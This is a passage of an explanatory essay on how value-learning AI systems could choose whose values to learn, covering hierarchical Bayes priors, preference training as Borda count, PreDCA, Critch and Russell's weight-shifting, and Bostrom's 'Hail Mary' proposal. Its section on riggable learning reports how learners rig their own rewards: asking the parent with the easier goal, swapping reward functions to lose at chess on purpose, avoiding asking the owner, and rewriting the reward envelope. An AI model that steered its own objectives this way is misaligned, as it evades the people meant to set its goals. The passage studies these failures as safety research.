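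No direct replication of the studies seems to have appeared. PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* quotes the researchers as hoping the experiment will be repeated in other regions and cultures and with other uses of AI. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) repeated a different veil experiment, with AI agents in place of the students. In 33 groups, the agents ranked four principles of justice and had to agree on one, as 34 groups of students had done. The agents' judgements sometimes differed from the students' and varied with the underlying model and the language, so a designer can't assume that simulated people behind a veil would choose as real people do.

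Using such results to set a prior is problematic. *Empirical research on ethical preferences*, a survey by Schokkaert and Tarroux (2021), reports that people's preferences behind a veil differ from their preferences when they act as a social planner. The designer of a value learner is much more like a planner, because she chooses for strangers and will not become one of them. The assistant in the harvesting studies also affected all four members of the group, so the results don't show what people would choose for an assistant that would serve only one of the four and would soon find out which.

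## Can the weights be learned from data about people?

A company that has already sold some robots has evidence about who buys them. Its designer can treat the mix of value functions among buyers as another unknown, estimate it from earlier customers and use the estimate as the prior for the next one. Statisticians call this *hierarchical Bayes* because it has two levels of uncertainty, one about how common each value function is in the population and one about which value function a particular person holds.

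### Learning the mix from earlier customers

Suppose the five people in the example are a random sample of buyers, and the robot's principal will be a sixth buyer. Before looking at the sample, the designer needs a prior over the proportions of buyers who hold A, B and C. The standard choice is a *Dirichlet distribution*, a prior over sets of proportions that add up to 1. It has one parameter $\alpha_U$ for each candidate $U$. This parameter works like a number of imaginary people who held $U$ before the survey began, so statisticians call it a *pseudo-count*. If $n_U$ of the $N$ people surveyed hold $U$, the probability that the next buyer holds it is

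$$P(U \mid \text{survey}) = \frac{n_U + \alpha_U}{N + \sum_V \alpha_V}$$

| People who hold A, B, C | Pseudo-count for each | Weights of A, B, C | X | Y | Z | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 1 | 0.01 | 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | 5.98 | 5.40 | 4.02 | X |
| 3, 1, 1 | 1 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 5 | 5.25 | 5 | Y |
| 3, 1, 1 | 100 | 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 | 3.38 | 5.01 | 6.62 | Z |
| 300, 100, 100 | 1 | 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | 5.98 | 5.40 | 4.02 | X |

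With five people, the robot chooses X if the pseudo-counts are below 0.6 each, Y if they are between 0.6 and 1.4, and Z if they are above 1.4. A pseudo-count of 1 makes every set of proportions equally likely, while Jeffreys's rule gives 1/2. Both are reasonable ways to express ignorance about a population, but the robot chooses Y with the first and X with the second.

With 500 people in the same proportions, the two thresholds rise to 60 and 140, so both rules lead to X. The main attraction of hierarchical Bayes is that every new customer supplies evidence that can correct the prior, though the designer still has to choose that prior without evidence. Correction takes longer if the designer lists many candidate value functions. If she adds 97 that nobody in the sample holds, with a pseudo-count of 1 each, A's probability is below 4% after five people and about 50% after 500.

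Under this approach, one customer's behaviour affects how the company's robots treat other customers. Suppose the weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and the sixth buyer picks Y over X. If people make mistakes one time in ten, the probability that A describes her falls to 1/10, and her robot switches to Z. Because her choice is also weak evidence about buyers in general, it lowers A's probability for the seventh buyer from 0.5 to about 0.456. That is enough to make the seventh buyer's robot start with Z before its owner has done anything. After a survey of 500 people, the same choice would change A's probability for the next buyer by less than 0.001.

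Real surveys record choices rather than value functions, so the assumed error rate matters here too. If 42% of buyers choose Y over X, an error rate of 10% implies that about 60% of all buyers hold A, while an error rate of 30% implies that 70% do. If the error rate is constant, choices between two options still can't distinguish B from C.

### Systems that learn a prior over goals

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from demonstrations of a task. A handful of demonstrations usually fits a great many reward functions, so Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used other tasks to learn what reward functions tend to look like. They represent the reward function as a neural network with starting parameters $\theta$. For a new task $T$, the program adjusts the parameters in small steps of the form

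$$\phi_T = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta L_T(\theta)$$

where $L_T$ measures how badly the reward function explains the demonstrations and $\alpha$ is the size of the step. Training searches for the $\theta$ from which a few such steps give the best explanation of further demonstrations of the same task. Because a few steps cannot move the parameters far, $\theta$ acts as the centre of a prior. The method matches Bayesian updating from a bell-shaped prior exactly in simple models, and only roughly in deep networks.

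Xu and colleagues tested the method in simulated houses, where an agent had to go to an object or carry it somewhere. After training on 1,004 tasks, the agent received five demonstrations of each new task. It succeeded in 77.3% of new tasks in familiar houses, compared with 65.4% for a network that had learned nothing from earlier tasks. In unfamiliar houses, the figures were 82.6% and 76.5%. Without the five demonstrations, the trained network succeeded in only 20.7% of new tasks in familiar houses, so the prior was useful mainly because a few demonstrations could correct it.

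A network trained to fit all the earlier tasks as well as possible on average scored 60.8% after the same five demonstrations, which was worse than a network trained from scratch. A designer who summarised her customers by their average value function could run into the same problem, because the average of many people's goals may be a poor guess about any one person's. The method also assumes that new tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks, which for a household robot means that future owners resemble past ones.

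In a larger example, *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) trains a program of the same name to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft. The task is an assistance game in which only the human can see the plan of the house. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible plans, so equal weights would not work. The goals come instead from houses that participants in an earlier study built when asked to make any house they liked. Laidlaw and colleagues shrank some of the larger houses to fit. The program trains on the human's actions in one house after another and learns to predict which block belongs in each position.

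They then tested the assistant on houses it had not seen in training. With a simulated human, it built about 26% of the house and cut the human's actions from 245 to 179. Sixteen real players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate one. Players were impressed that the assistant would often remove the remaining misplaced blocks after they removed one or two.

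The prior over planners also came from data. The simulated human learned partly from 18 building sessions by five people. The researchers had chosen each person's plan and displayed it on the screen, so they could see how goals turned into actions, mistakes included. Nobody can display a person's values this way, so the method doesn't answer Armstrong and Mindermann's objection that behaviour alone can't separate values from mistakes. The sixteen players also built houses from the same collection as the training houses. The assistant might have been much less helpful to someone who wanted a different kind of building, such as a ruin with no roof.

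Other researchers want to learn values in terms that people would recognise, such as safety or comfort. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues infer both what each value means in a given setting and how much weight each agent gives it (*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). They tested this on simulated firefighters and simulated drivers choosing routes. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) argues that it is better to learn a set of value systems for different groups in a society than a single aggregate.

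*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extended this to tasks with many steps. Its algorithm sorts people into groups and learns a set of weights and a policy for each. It is designed to reproduce each person's preferences accurately while avoiding groups that are nearly alike. In a simulated society of 15 firefighters with five different sets of weights, it usually found four groups and reproduced about 97% of the preferences. In a driving task with 28 agents and 14 sets of weights, it found between four and six groups and reproduced about 91%.

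The sizes of such groups could serve as a prior for a new principal. But the preference for few, distinct groups makes small minorities less likely to get their own group. If one person in a hundred disagrees with the nearest group about a tenth of all comparisons, leaving her there lowers average accuracy by only 0.001, while a separate group for her would closely resemble the existing one. The method also assumes that people nearly agree about what each value means and differ only in how much weight they give it. That may be true of "comfort" in a car, but it is unlikely to be true of "fairness" in a household.

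### The weights hidden in preference training

Chatbot developers already learn from data about people, though they seldom describe the result as a prior over values. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare pairs of answers, and a *reward model* learns to predict which answer people will prefer. Developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that score well. They usually pool the comparisons and train the reward model without information about who made each one.

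Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that with enough data, and with every pair of options equally likely to come up, the standard method ranks options by their *Borda count*. This is an old voting rule. If $p(a,b)$ is the share of comparisons in which $a$ beats $b$, and there are $m$ options, one can write an option's score as

$$B(a) = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{b \neq a} p(a,b)$$

In the five-person example, three people prefer X to each of the other options, so X scores 0.6. Three people prefer Y to Z and two prefer it to X, so Y scores 0.5. The table counts ties as half and shows what happens if the designer adds W, the option that A scores at −90 and everyone else scores at 0, and then a second version of W that differs only in the colour of a folder.

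| Options compared | X | Y | Z | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, Y, Z | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | X |
| X, Y, Z, W | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.60 | X and Y |
| X, Y, Z and two versions of W | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.70 | Y |

Everyone prefers Y to W, but the people who hold B and C are indifferent between X and W. Y therefore gets a full win against each version of W, while X gets only a partial win. The people and their values stay the same throughout, and nobody wants W.

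The Borda count is in effect another normalisation. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that it replaces each person's score for an option with that option's rank among all her scores. The −90 counts only as last place, however bad it is. This is why the college-admissions chatbot learned to mention the Pell Grant less. One advantage of ignoring how strongly people prefer an option is that nobody can dominate the result by having extreme preferences.

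People can still gain by misreporting their preferences. If the people who hold B and C answer honestly, X wins and they get nothing. If they pretend to prefer Y to Z, Y's score rises from 0.5 to 0.7 and Y wins, which gives them 4 and 5 points.

No algorithm can always recover the average of people's value functions from pooled comparisons. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove this in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* for as few as two people and two options, even with unlimited data. Suppose two people choose by the exponential formula and together pick option *a* over option *b* 45% of the time. One might pick *a* 80% of the time and the other 10%, which puts their average score for *a* 0.4 points below their average for *b*. Or the first might pick *a* almost 90% of the time and the second only once in a million times, which makes the gap about 5.8 points. The pooled data are identical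 in both cases, but recording who made each choice would distinguish them.

Procaccia and colleagues are mainly concerned with duplicates. They call an algorithm *robust to approximate clones* if adding a near-copy of an option hardly changes the rewards it learns, and they prove that the standard method is not robust in this sense. To illustrate this, they had a language model write answers to the request "Describe Paris" and simulate three types of reader, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. The reward model scored answers about romance highest on average. After the researchers added near-copies of some answers, it scored answers about art highest. They make no claim about how often this happens in real training data.

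Their remedy weights each answer by the share of all possible answers that lie closer to it than to any other answer in the data. Near-copies then split one answer's weight, and in the Paris test the scores barely changed. In the table above, the two versions of W would share the weight of one, which would restore the tie between X and Y. The remedy would not restore X's original lead, because W is a distinct option.

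The remedy also depends on how the designer measures closeness between answers. Procaccia and colleagues assume that everyone gives similar scores to answers that are close together. But a program may rate two medical answers that differ by the word "not" as nearly identical, even though they would have very different effects on a patient. And the remedy corrects only for duplicate answers, so a person who makes a thousand comparisons still has a hundred times as much influence as one who makes ten.

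Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest detecting disagreement hidden in pooled data by learning a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score. They trained a model on data in which some people had judged answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness, with no labels showing which was which. The answers explained 53% of the variation in scores, compared with 89% and 77% when the model learned from only one kind of judgement. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, using the low end of each range meant the reward model ranked the harmful answer higher 13% of the time, compared with 25% under the standard method. Ranking answers this way resembles maximin, and gives extra influence to whoever dislikes an answer most.

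### Treating votes as evidence about one best value function

Another approach treats aggregation itself as Bayesian inference. It assumes that there is one best value function $U^*$ for everybody, and that each person's vote $V_i$ is a noisy measurement of it. If the errors are independent, then

$$P(U^* \mid V_1, \dots, V_n) \propto P(U^*) \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(V_i \mid U^*)$$

This forces the designer to state what kinds of errors she thinks votes contain, which ordinary voting rules leave implicit. Simple assumptions about the errors lead to something like majority voting, and she can add more complicated ones. She can also use the prior to protect basic rights, by assigning a very low probability to the best value function violating them.

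If we assume that there is a single best value function, we have to treat all disagreement as error. Suppose each person votes for the better of X and Z with probability 0.6, and the two are equally likely to be better at the start. After three votes for X and two for Z, the probability that X is better is 60%. After 300 votes for X and 200 for Z, the odds in favour of X are about $4 \times 10^{17}$ to 1, even though 40% of the people still want Z. Under the Dirichlet model, the weight of X's supporters stays at about 60% after the same 500 votes, because the minority are treated as people with different values.

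The same arithmetic weakens the protection for rights. If the prior odds against violating a right are a trillion to one, a margin of 69 votes in favour of the violation is enough to overturn them. To protect the right from any majority, the designer has to impose a fixed constraint that votes can't change. The protection then comes from her moral judgement, not from the votes.

She could let people belong to several groups with different values. But to average over the groups and get a single $U^*$, she needs a weight for each group, and the formula doesn't determine whether that weight should reflect the group's size. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) rejects the underlying assumption that there is a correct target, on the grounds of value pluralism, the view that people have different and sometimes irreconcilable values. Someone who believes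 in moral truth can disagree, but would still have to explain why votes are evidence of it. The approach works best where people share a goal and differ about how to reach it, as when a household votes on the quickest route to the airport.

### Weights that change with the situation

Survey answers may also fit the robot's actual situation badly. In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2025) consider systems that weight moral theories by the share of people who favour each one. Researchers often measure these shares with simplified dilemmas in which the consequences are certain. Szabo and Modgil propose adjusting the weights when the system acts, for instance by reducing the weight of a theory that relies on forecasts when the system has little time to make them. They call the adjusted weights context-adjusted credences.

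In one example, a firefighting robot in a hospital under blockade can save either a store of insulin in the left room or an unconscious patient in the right room. Under one theory, which has a weight of 0.6, the robot judges each act by its forecast consequences. Under the other, which has a weight of 0.4, it follows a rule where one applies and uses forecasts otherwise. A rule about saving lives covers the patient, but no rule covers the insulin.

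| | Left room: weight | Left room: score | Right room: weight | Right room: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts only | 0.6 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Rules, then forecasts | 0.4 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Weighted total | | 2.2 | | 2.61 |

Forecasts are unreliable here, so the method multiplies a theory's weight by 0.1 wherever the theory depends on one. In the left room this reduces both theories' weights, and rescaling them to sum to 1 returns them to 0.6 and 0.4. In the right room it reduces only the first theory's weight, so the second gets most of the weight. The robot therefore goes to the right room, although both theories prefer the left.

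This violates the *weak Pareto principle*, which says that if every theory ranks one action above another, the overall ranking must too. Szabo and Modgil prove that this can happen under a broad class of rules, including expected value. They don't regard it as a defect, and compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. In their illustration, women had higher admission rates than men in each department of the University of California, Berkeley, but a lower rate overall, because more of them applied to departments that were hard to get into.

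The comparison with Berkeley explains the arithmetic but doesn't justify using different weights for each action. Men and women at Berkeley were different groups of applicants, so it made sense to weight the departments differently for each. In the hospital, the same two theories apply to both rooms. If the robot's forecasts are unreliable, the natural remedy is to trust them less, which would change each theory's scores. Both theories might then score the right room higher, and the robot could go there without overriding either. Szabo and Modgil are right that a survey about simplified dilemmas may be a poor guide to a burning hospital, but varying the weights by action is a bad way to correct for that.

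### Which people, and how much influence?

An accurate survey still describes only the people it covers. Suppose the company finds that 300 buyers hold A, 100 hold B and 100 hold C. The buyers who hold A live alone, and each of the others lives with one person who shares their values. A survey of buyers gives A a share of 3/5 and leads to X. A survey of everyone who lives with a robot gives A a share of 3/7 and leads to Z. Both surveys are accurate, and larger samples would make them more precise but would not make them agree. The designer has to decide whether the robot serves its buyer or its household before she can choose between them.

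If the principal is a random buyer, weights that match how common each value function is will reduce the robot's mistakes overall but concentrate them on unusual owners. Suppose 999 buyers in 1,000 hold A and one holds B. If people err one time in ten, the owner who holds B must choose Y over X four times before her robot considers B more probable than A. With equal weights, one choice would be enough. The company could reasonably accept some extra mistakes with typical owners so that the robot learns her values sooner, especially if its early mistakes are hard to undo.

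If the weights are shares of influence, a survey can't determine them. Suppose a robot controls the only lift in a block of flats. Ninety-five residents want it to give priority to deliveries, and five can't use the stairs. Even a survey that measured how much each resident would lose couldn't show whether the five should have a twentieth of the influence, or more because they depend on the lift. The designer could ask the residents that question too, but she would then have to decide how much weight to give each answer.

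## Can the system work out for itself whose values to learn?

A designer who cannot say who the principal is might treat that as one more fact for the system to discover. She would give the system a rule for finding the right person, such as "whoever built you" or "whoever answers when you ask", instead of a weighted list of people. How much this helps depends on how much of the answer she has to put into the rule.

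### Finding the agent that created the system

PreDCA, a proposal by the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy, takes its name from precursor detection, classification and assistance. Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning Theoretic Agenda Status 2023*, describes a later version, which she now calls Computational Superimitation, and says it is still informal. Nobody tells the system what to value. It starts from hypotheses about the whole universe and goes through five steps:

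1. Under each hypothesis, work out which programs the universe is running, counting a person's mind as a program. A program is running if the physical world would have been different had the program produced a different output.
2. Pick out the programs that are agents, meaning that they pursue some goal unusually well, and estimate each one's value function.
3. Find the *precursors*, which are the agents that could have prevented the system from existing.
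4. Choose the user from among the precursors.
5. Act on the user's value function, averaging over the hypotheses according to their probabilities.

The precursors include the engineer who pressed the start button, her cat, which could have chewed through the power cable, and any aliens who could have invaded in time to stop the project, so the fourth step matters a great deal. Kosoy suggests starting the system in a room with its user, who can see everything it outputs while its camera watches her. No other agent would affect the system and be affected by it as quickly. Kosoy assumes a single user, leaves groups for later, and warns that no other agent should be in the room.

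This rule lets the system find the person in the room, but Kosoy, not the system, decided that this person should be the principal. A household robot following the rule might pick the technician who tested it at the factory, or the child who opened the box. A manufacturer would determine the principal by choosing where to switch the robot on.

### Complexity and the prior over policies

One version of the second step gives a value function $U$ the probability

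$$P(U) \propto \frac{2^{-K(U)}}{\Pr_{\pi \sim \xi}\left[U(\pi) \geq U(\pi_G)\right]}$$

Here $\pi_G$ is the agent's own policy and $\xi$ is a prior over policies. The numerator is the simplicity prior described earlier, and the denominator is the probability that a policy drawn at random from $\xi$ would serve $U$ at least as well as the agent does. A value function therefore gets a high probability if it is simple and the agent serves it much better than chance.

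The formula gives little weight to the idea that the woman who searches for her papers every morning hates searching, because if she did, almost any other policy would serve her values better. In effect, it builds in the normative assumption that people do better than chance at serving their own values.

The formula may also exclude the idea that she simply values doing exactly what she does, depending on $\xi$. Suppose she makes 1,000 decisions with four options each, and a 500-bit program reproduces all of them. These numbers, like the others in the table, are invented.

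| What she values | Length of $U$ in bits | Weight if $\xi$ treats all sequences of actions equally | Weight if $\xi$ favours short programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding her papers | 100 | $2^{-100} / 2^{-200} = 2^{100}$ | $2^{-100} / 2^{-160} = 2^{60}$ |
| Doing exactly what she does | 500 | $2^{-500} / 2^{-2000} = 2^{1500}$ | $2^{-500} / 2^{-500} = 1$ |

If all sequences of actions get equal weight, the useless explanation is far more probable than the sensible one, because a random sequence would almost never match hers. Under a simplicity prior over policies, the program that describes her behaviour is as improbable as the value function that rewards it. These improbabilities cancel, so the sensible explanation is more probable.

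The simplicity prior also has a drawback. A program that tries every action and keeps the best one for $U$ is only a little longer than $U$, so a random draw will produce it fairly often. This limits how much credit even a very capable agent can get for serving $U$ well. Kosoy accepts this and expects a realistic version to use a complexity measure that also counts a program's running time.

Another objection is that the formula may find what people's behaviour promotes rather than what they would endorse. One value function might measure happiness by certain chemicals in the brain, and another by what people would call happiness after careful thought. Ordinary human behaviour probably serves both about equally well. If the chemical version is 20 bits shorter, it gets about a million times the weight of the other. A system that acted on it might keep everyone's brain in a vat.

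Even a perfect agent's behaviour would not fully determine its values. Kosoy had conjectured that they would be unique up to local changes of scale, but a commenter pointed out that a Go player's winning strategy stays the same if some strange position is worth −1.01 instead of −1. Kosoy agreed that the conjecture was false as she had stated it, since one can change the scores that follow an action the agent never takes without affecting its behaviour. This is a serious gap for a value learner because a powerful system could bring about many outcomes that its user never faced, and the user's behaviour gives the least evidence about those.

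Nobody could run the formula exactly, because no program can compute $K$ for every function. The usual reply is that the system could make increasingly good estimates, as mathematicians do about statements they haven't proved. Kosoy likewise treats the formula as a specification that some practical algorithm might approximate, although she doesn't yet know the details. The approximation would have to be good, because a small change in the length of a value function's shortest program greatly changes the function's weight.

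A prior over universes that favours simple hypotheses may also lead the system to conclude that it is living in a simulation, since a simulated world can be simpler to describe than ours. Whoever ran the simulation would then be a precursor, and the system might mistake them for the user. The original proposal discards any hypothesis that contains a precursor that is clearly not a human, an animal or an earlier AI. It leaves open how to normalise the value functions found under different hypotheses before adding them up.

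A major advantage of PreDCA is that the system gains nothing by changing the user's mind, because PreDCA takes her values only from before the system started. The disadvantage is that if she later changed her mind for good reasons, the system would go on serving her earlier values, unless those included a wish to be able to change.

### Choosing which parent to ask

A system that learns values by asking people what they want may steer what it learns towards values that are easy to satisfy. Armstrong named this problem *motivated value selection* in 2015.

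*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who is unsure whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child knows that its mother would say "banker" and its father "doctor", and it will accept the answer of whichever parent it asks. Until it asks, it gives the banker and doctor reward functions a probability of 1/2 each. Succeeding as a banker is worth 10 under the banker reward function, and succeeding as a doctor is worth 1 under the doctor reward function.

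| Action | Probability of the banker reward function afterwards | Expected reward from the better career |
|---|---|---|
| Ask neither parent | 1/2 | 5 |
| Ask the mother | 1 | 10 |
| Ask the father | 0 | 1 |

So the child asks its mother, but it learns nothing because it already knew what she would say. People who are really learning can't expect a question to move their beliefs in a known direction, because if they knew the answer would convince them, they should be convinced already. The child's probabilities are a rule for turning conversations into goals, rather than a description of any fact about which career is right. The child picks the conversation that leads to the most rewarding goal.

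It will even do so when that leaves it worse off whichever reward function is right. Suppose asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 point under both reward functions. The child still asks her, because 9 is more than 1. Yet it gets 9 instead of 10 under the banker reward function, and 0 instead of 1 under the doctor reward function.

Dewey's value learner can have the same problem, because it judges each possible future by the weights it would have in that future. If those weights depend on whom it asks, it will ask people whose values are easy to satisfy. Suppose a robot will serve whichever of the five people in the running example it asks first, and option Z has run out. Someone who holds A can still get 10, while the people who hold B and C can get at most 4 and 5, respectively. The robot will ask one of the three who hold A and ignore the values of the other two.

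### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *unriggable* if the system's behaviour can't change the average reward function it expects to end up with. In symbols,

$$\sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi) \sum_{R} P(R \mid h)\,R$$

must be the same for every policy $\pi$, where $h$ is a complete history and $R$ a reward function. The same must hold if one starts from any point partway through a history. Otherwise the process is *riggable*.

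A process is *uninfluenceable* if it meets a stricter condition, that the right reward function depends only on what the world is like:

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h)$$

Here $\mu$ is a possible environment, and the designer fixes $P(R \mid \mu)$ in advance. The system's actions can help it find out which environment it is in, but they do not affect which reward function is right in that environment.

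The child's rule of accepting a parent's answer can fall into any of three classes, depending on what the child believes about its parents.

| Belief about the parents' answers | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Type of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations are equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
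| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

In the middle row, neither parent offers better odds, so the child can't steer the result toward the one it prefers. But if the parents disagree, the career still depends on which parent the child happens to ask.

Unriggable learning can still go badly wrong. In another example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions without swapping the sides, so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. Each reward function has a probability of 1/2 whether or not the agent swaps them, so the process is unriggable. The agent will make the swap because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning.

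The researchers also trained agents on a small grid with money for the banker, a stethoscope for the doctor and a square for each parent. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1, and the mother's answer was treated as correct. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent learned to go straight to the money without asking. It expected a reward of 4.9, because the banker reward function still had a probability of 1/2. Judged by the mother's answer, it earned −0.1, while fetching the stethoscope would have earned 0.9. When all four combinations of the parents' answers were equally likely, the agent asked the father because he was closer. It expected 5.2 but earned an average of 2.45 by the mother's answer, compared with 5.0 for an agent that asked her.

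Of these failures, refusing to ask seems the most likely to occur in a product. A robot that predicts its owner would probably give it a tedious job can score higher on its own objective if it never asks what the owner wants.

### What the remedy requires of the prior

Armstrong and colleagues' remedy is to make the right reward function depend on something the system can't change. Suppose someone tells a system to maximise the reward function written in an envelope. The learning process is uninfluenceable if she wrote it an hour ago, but if she will write it in an hour, the system can get to the envelope first and write its own. If the instruction instead refers to what she *would have* written had nobody switched the system on, the process is again uninfluenceable, because nothing the system writes is evidence about that.

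A designer can make any learning process uninfluenceable by picking a default policy and defining the right reward function as the one the system would have learned by following it. In the grid experiments, the default was to walk to the mother, so the right career was whatever she would say. That stopped the manipulation, but only because the researchers had already decided which parent to believe. A default of walking to the father would have made the process just as uninfluenceable.

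With an uninfluenceable process, the designer no longer sets the prior over value functions directly. It follows from two other choices:

$$P(R) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu)$$

Evidence can correct $P(\mu)$, which is an ordinary prior over facts, but not $P(R \mid \mu)$, the rule for whose word counts in each possible world, because the system uses that rule to interpret all the evidence. If the designer can't choose between the parents, she could give each reward function probability 1/2 whenever the parents disagree. The child would then gain nothing by choosing whom to ask. It would still become a banker, because half of 10 is more than half of 1, so its choice would depend on how the two reward functions' scales compare.

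Armstrong and colleagues admit that the remedy requires designers to define a lot in advance, including "asking" and "parent". They also say that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. This is a problem for a designer who doesn't know whose values to learn, because she has an especially strong reason to leave the rule open to revision, and doing so gives the system something to manipulate.

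### Shifting weight to whoever predicts better

Critch and Russell start with several principals whose weights change with experience. Their cake bet was a single case of a general theorem, which Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, had derived in an earlier form. If a policy is Pareto-optimal for principals with different beliefs, then at each step it maximises

$$\sum_j w_j\,P_j(o \mid a)\;\mathbb{E}_j[U_j]$$

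where $w_j$ is principal $j$'s starting weight and $P_j(o \mid a)$ is the probability that $j$'s beliefs gave to what the system has observed, given its actions. The last term is $j$'s expected utility by $j$'s own beliefs. Each principal's influence grows or shrinks with the accuracy of her predictions.

Fixed weights can't do as well in the principals' own judgment. In the cake example, a robot that gives Alice a constant weight below 1/3 gives Bob the whole cake, and one that gives her a weight above 2/3 gives her the whole cake. In between, it splits the cake. None of these robots offers both of them the expected 27 that each gets from the bet.

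The weights can shift a lot even when people disagree only slightly. Suppose Alice and Bob share a household robot and start with equal weights. Alice thinks that each parcel has an 80% chance of arriving on time, and Bob thinks 60%. After ten parcels arrive on time, Alice's weight is about 18 times Bob's. Bob has lost nearly all his say over unrelated matters, such as when the robot vacuums, because he was less confident that parcels would arrive on time.

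The parcels provide no evidence about whose preferences deserve more weight. If Alice and Bob swapped opinions about the post but kept their own preferences, the same ten parcels would shift the weight to Bob.

The principals' consent is a good reason to honour a bet they knowingly make, but a weaker reason to build bets into a shared robot, because the principals can't both be right. If red and green cakes are equally common, the robot that bets gives Alice and Bob 15 each on average, while one that always splits the cake gives them 20 each. Critch and Russell assume that the principals know each other's beliefs and still disagree, and they suggest that future systems should first help principals share information. They also note that a principal who loses the bet might no longer be willing to honour the agreement.

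The theorem also reveals a possible mistake for a designer with a single unknown principal. She might combine each possible owner with that owner's beliefs in one hypothesis, such as "the owner is Alice, and the world works the way Alice thinks it does". Bayes' rule would then shift probability towards Alice with every punctual parcel, exactly as the bet does, although the parcels have nothing to do with who bought the robot. The designer can avoid this by using the same beliefs about the post under every hypothesis about the owner.

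The designer has to list the principals and set their starting weights, because the shifting weights don't reveal who the principals are. The theorem allows any starting weights. Choosing the principals and their starting weights is part of the negotiation that Critch and Russell hope to make easier, for example between countries that might otherwise race to build separate systems.

### Deferring to other superintelligences

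In *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) proposes a fallback for builders who run out of time to specify human values. They could give the system the goal of following the lead of other superintelligences that may exist elsewhere in the universe or beyond it. Some of these might have values close to ours, so the result could be much better than if the system pursued an arbitrary goal such as making paperclips.

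In the earliest version, the system copies whatever it believes those superintelligences would build. This requires a measure of similarity, and a crude physical measure might rate a large person as more similar to a cylinder of the same size than to a small person. In a later version, the system works out what program each superintelligence would tell it to run if asked. The superintelligences could then take account of the people who live here, but the designer has to define a superintelligent agent and an imaginary conversation with one.

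Bostrom's new idea was *value porosity*. The designer gives the system a wish that it can't satisfy alone but that others can satisfy with very few resources. For example, it might want every distant superintelligence to create a particular one-megabyte file, which Bostrom calls a cookie. The systems don't need to exchange messages. Each predicts what the other would do in return and acts on that prediction, which is called *acausal trade*. A distant superintelligence makes the file because it expects that our system will give the distant superintelligence's wishes some influence here.

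The designer can combine this wish with her best attempt at specifying human values, $U_1$. When $U_1$ is at least zero, the combined function is

$$U = U_1(1 + \gamma U_2) + \varepsilon U_2$$

where $U_2$ is the fraction of other superintelligences that make the cookie, $\gamma$ sets how much the system cares about this, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that keeps the wish alive if $U_1$ is zero.

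Suppose the attempt fails and $U_1$ counts paperclips, the system controls 10¹¹ galaxies, and $\gamma$ is 0.1. Persuading 1% of the others to make cookies multiplies the system's score by 1.001, so it would give up about 10⁸ galaxies for that. If the others capture 1% of this surplus, 1% of them are friendly to humans, and those give human interests 1% of their influence, people end up with 100 galaxies. (Bostrom's figures are ten times larger, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) Even 100 galaxies would be an extraordinary amount for the human race, though the three 1% figures are only illustrations.

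### Who gets a vote, and which filters apply

Bostrom considers several ways of counting. If $U_2$ were the fraction of large regions of space that contain a cookie, its value could hardly change in a universe where superintelligences are extremely rare, and the system would ignore it. If $U_2$ were the fraction of all superintelligences that make a cookie, each would have a reason to copy itself to gain votes. He therefore counts only superintelligences that no other superintelligence caused to exist. That removes the reward for copying, but each could still gain by preventing others from arising. To stop our system from doing this, he suggests also excluding any superintelligences that our system could have affected.

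The number of voters also needs a limit, because our system has a finite amount of influence to offer. With enough voters, each one's share would be worth no more than the resources needed to make a cookie. Bostrom proposes limiting the voters to a *catchment area*, such as the nearest *N* superintelligences. He also adds an exclusivity clause, under which a cookie counts only if its maker built it to trade with our system. Without that clause, our system might offer nothing and rely on others to trade for the cookies it wants.

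These rules give every independent superintelligence in the area an equal vote, whatever it values. To favour friendly ones, the designer needs a filter that she can program and that correlates with good values. As an illustration, Bostrom describes a filter that accepts superintelligences that began as something like an emulated brain and rejects those that came from genetic algorithms, though he doesn't claim that the first kind is friendlier. The best filter would select for human-friendly values directly, but a designer who could program that would need the proposal much less.

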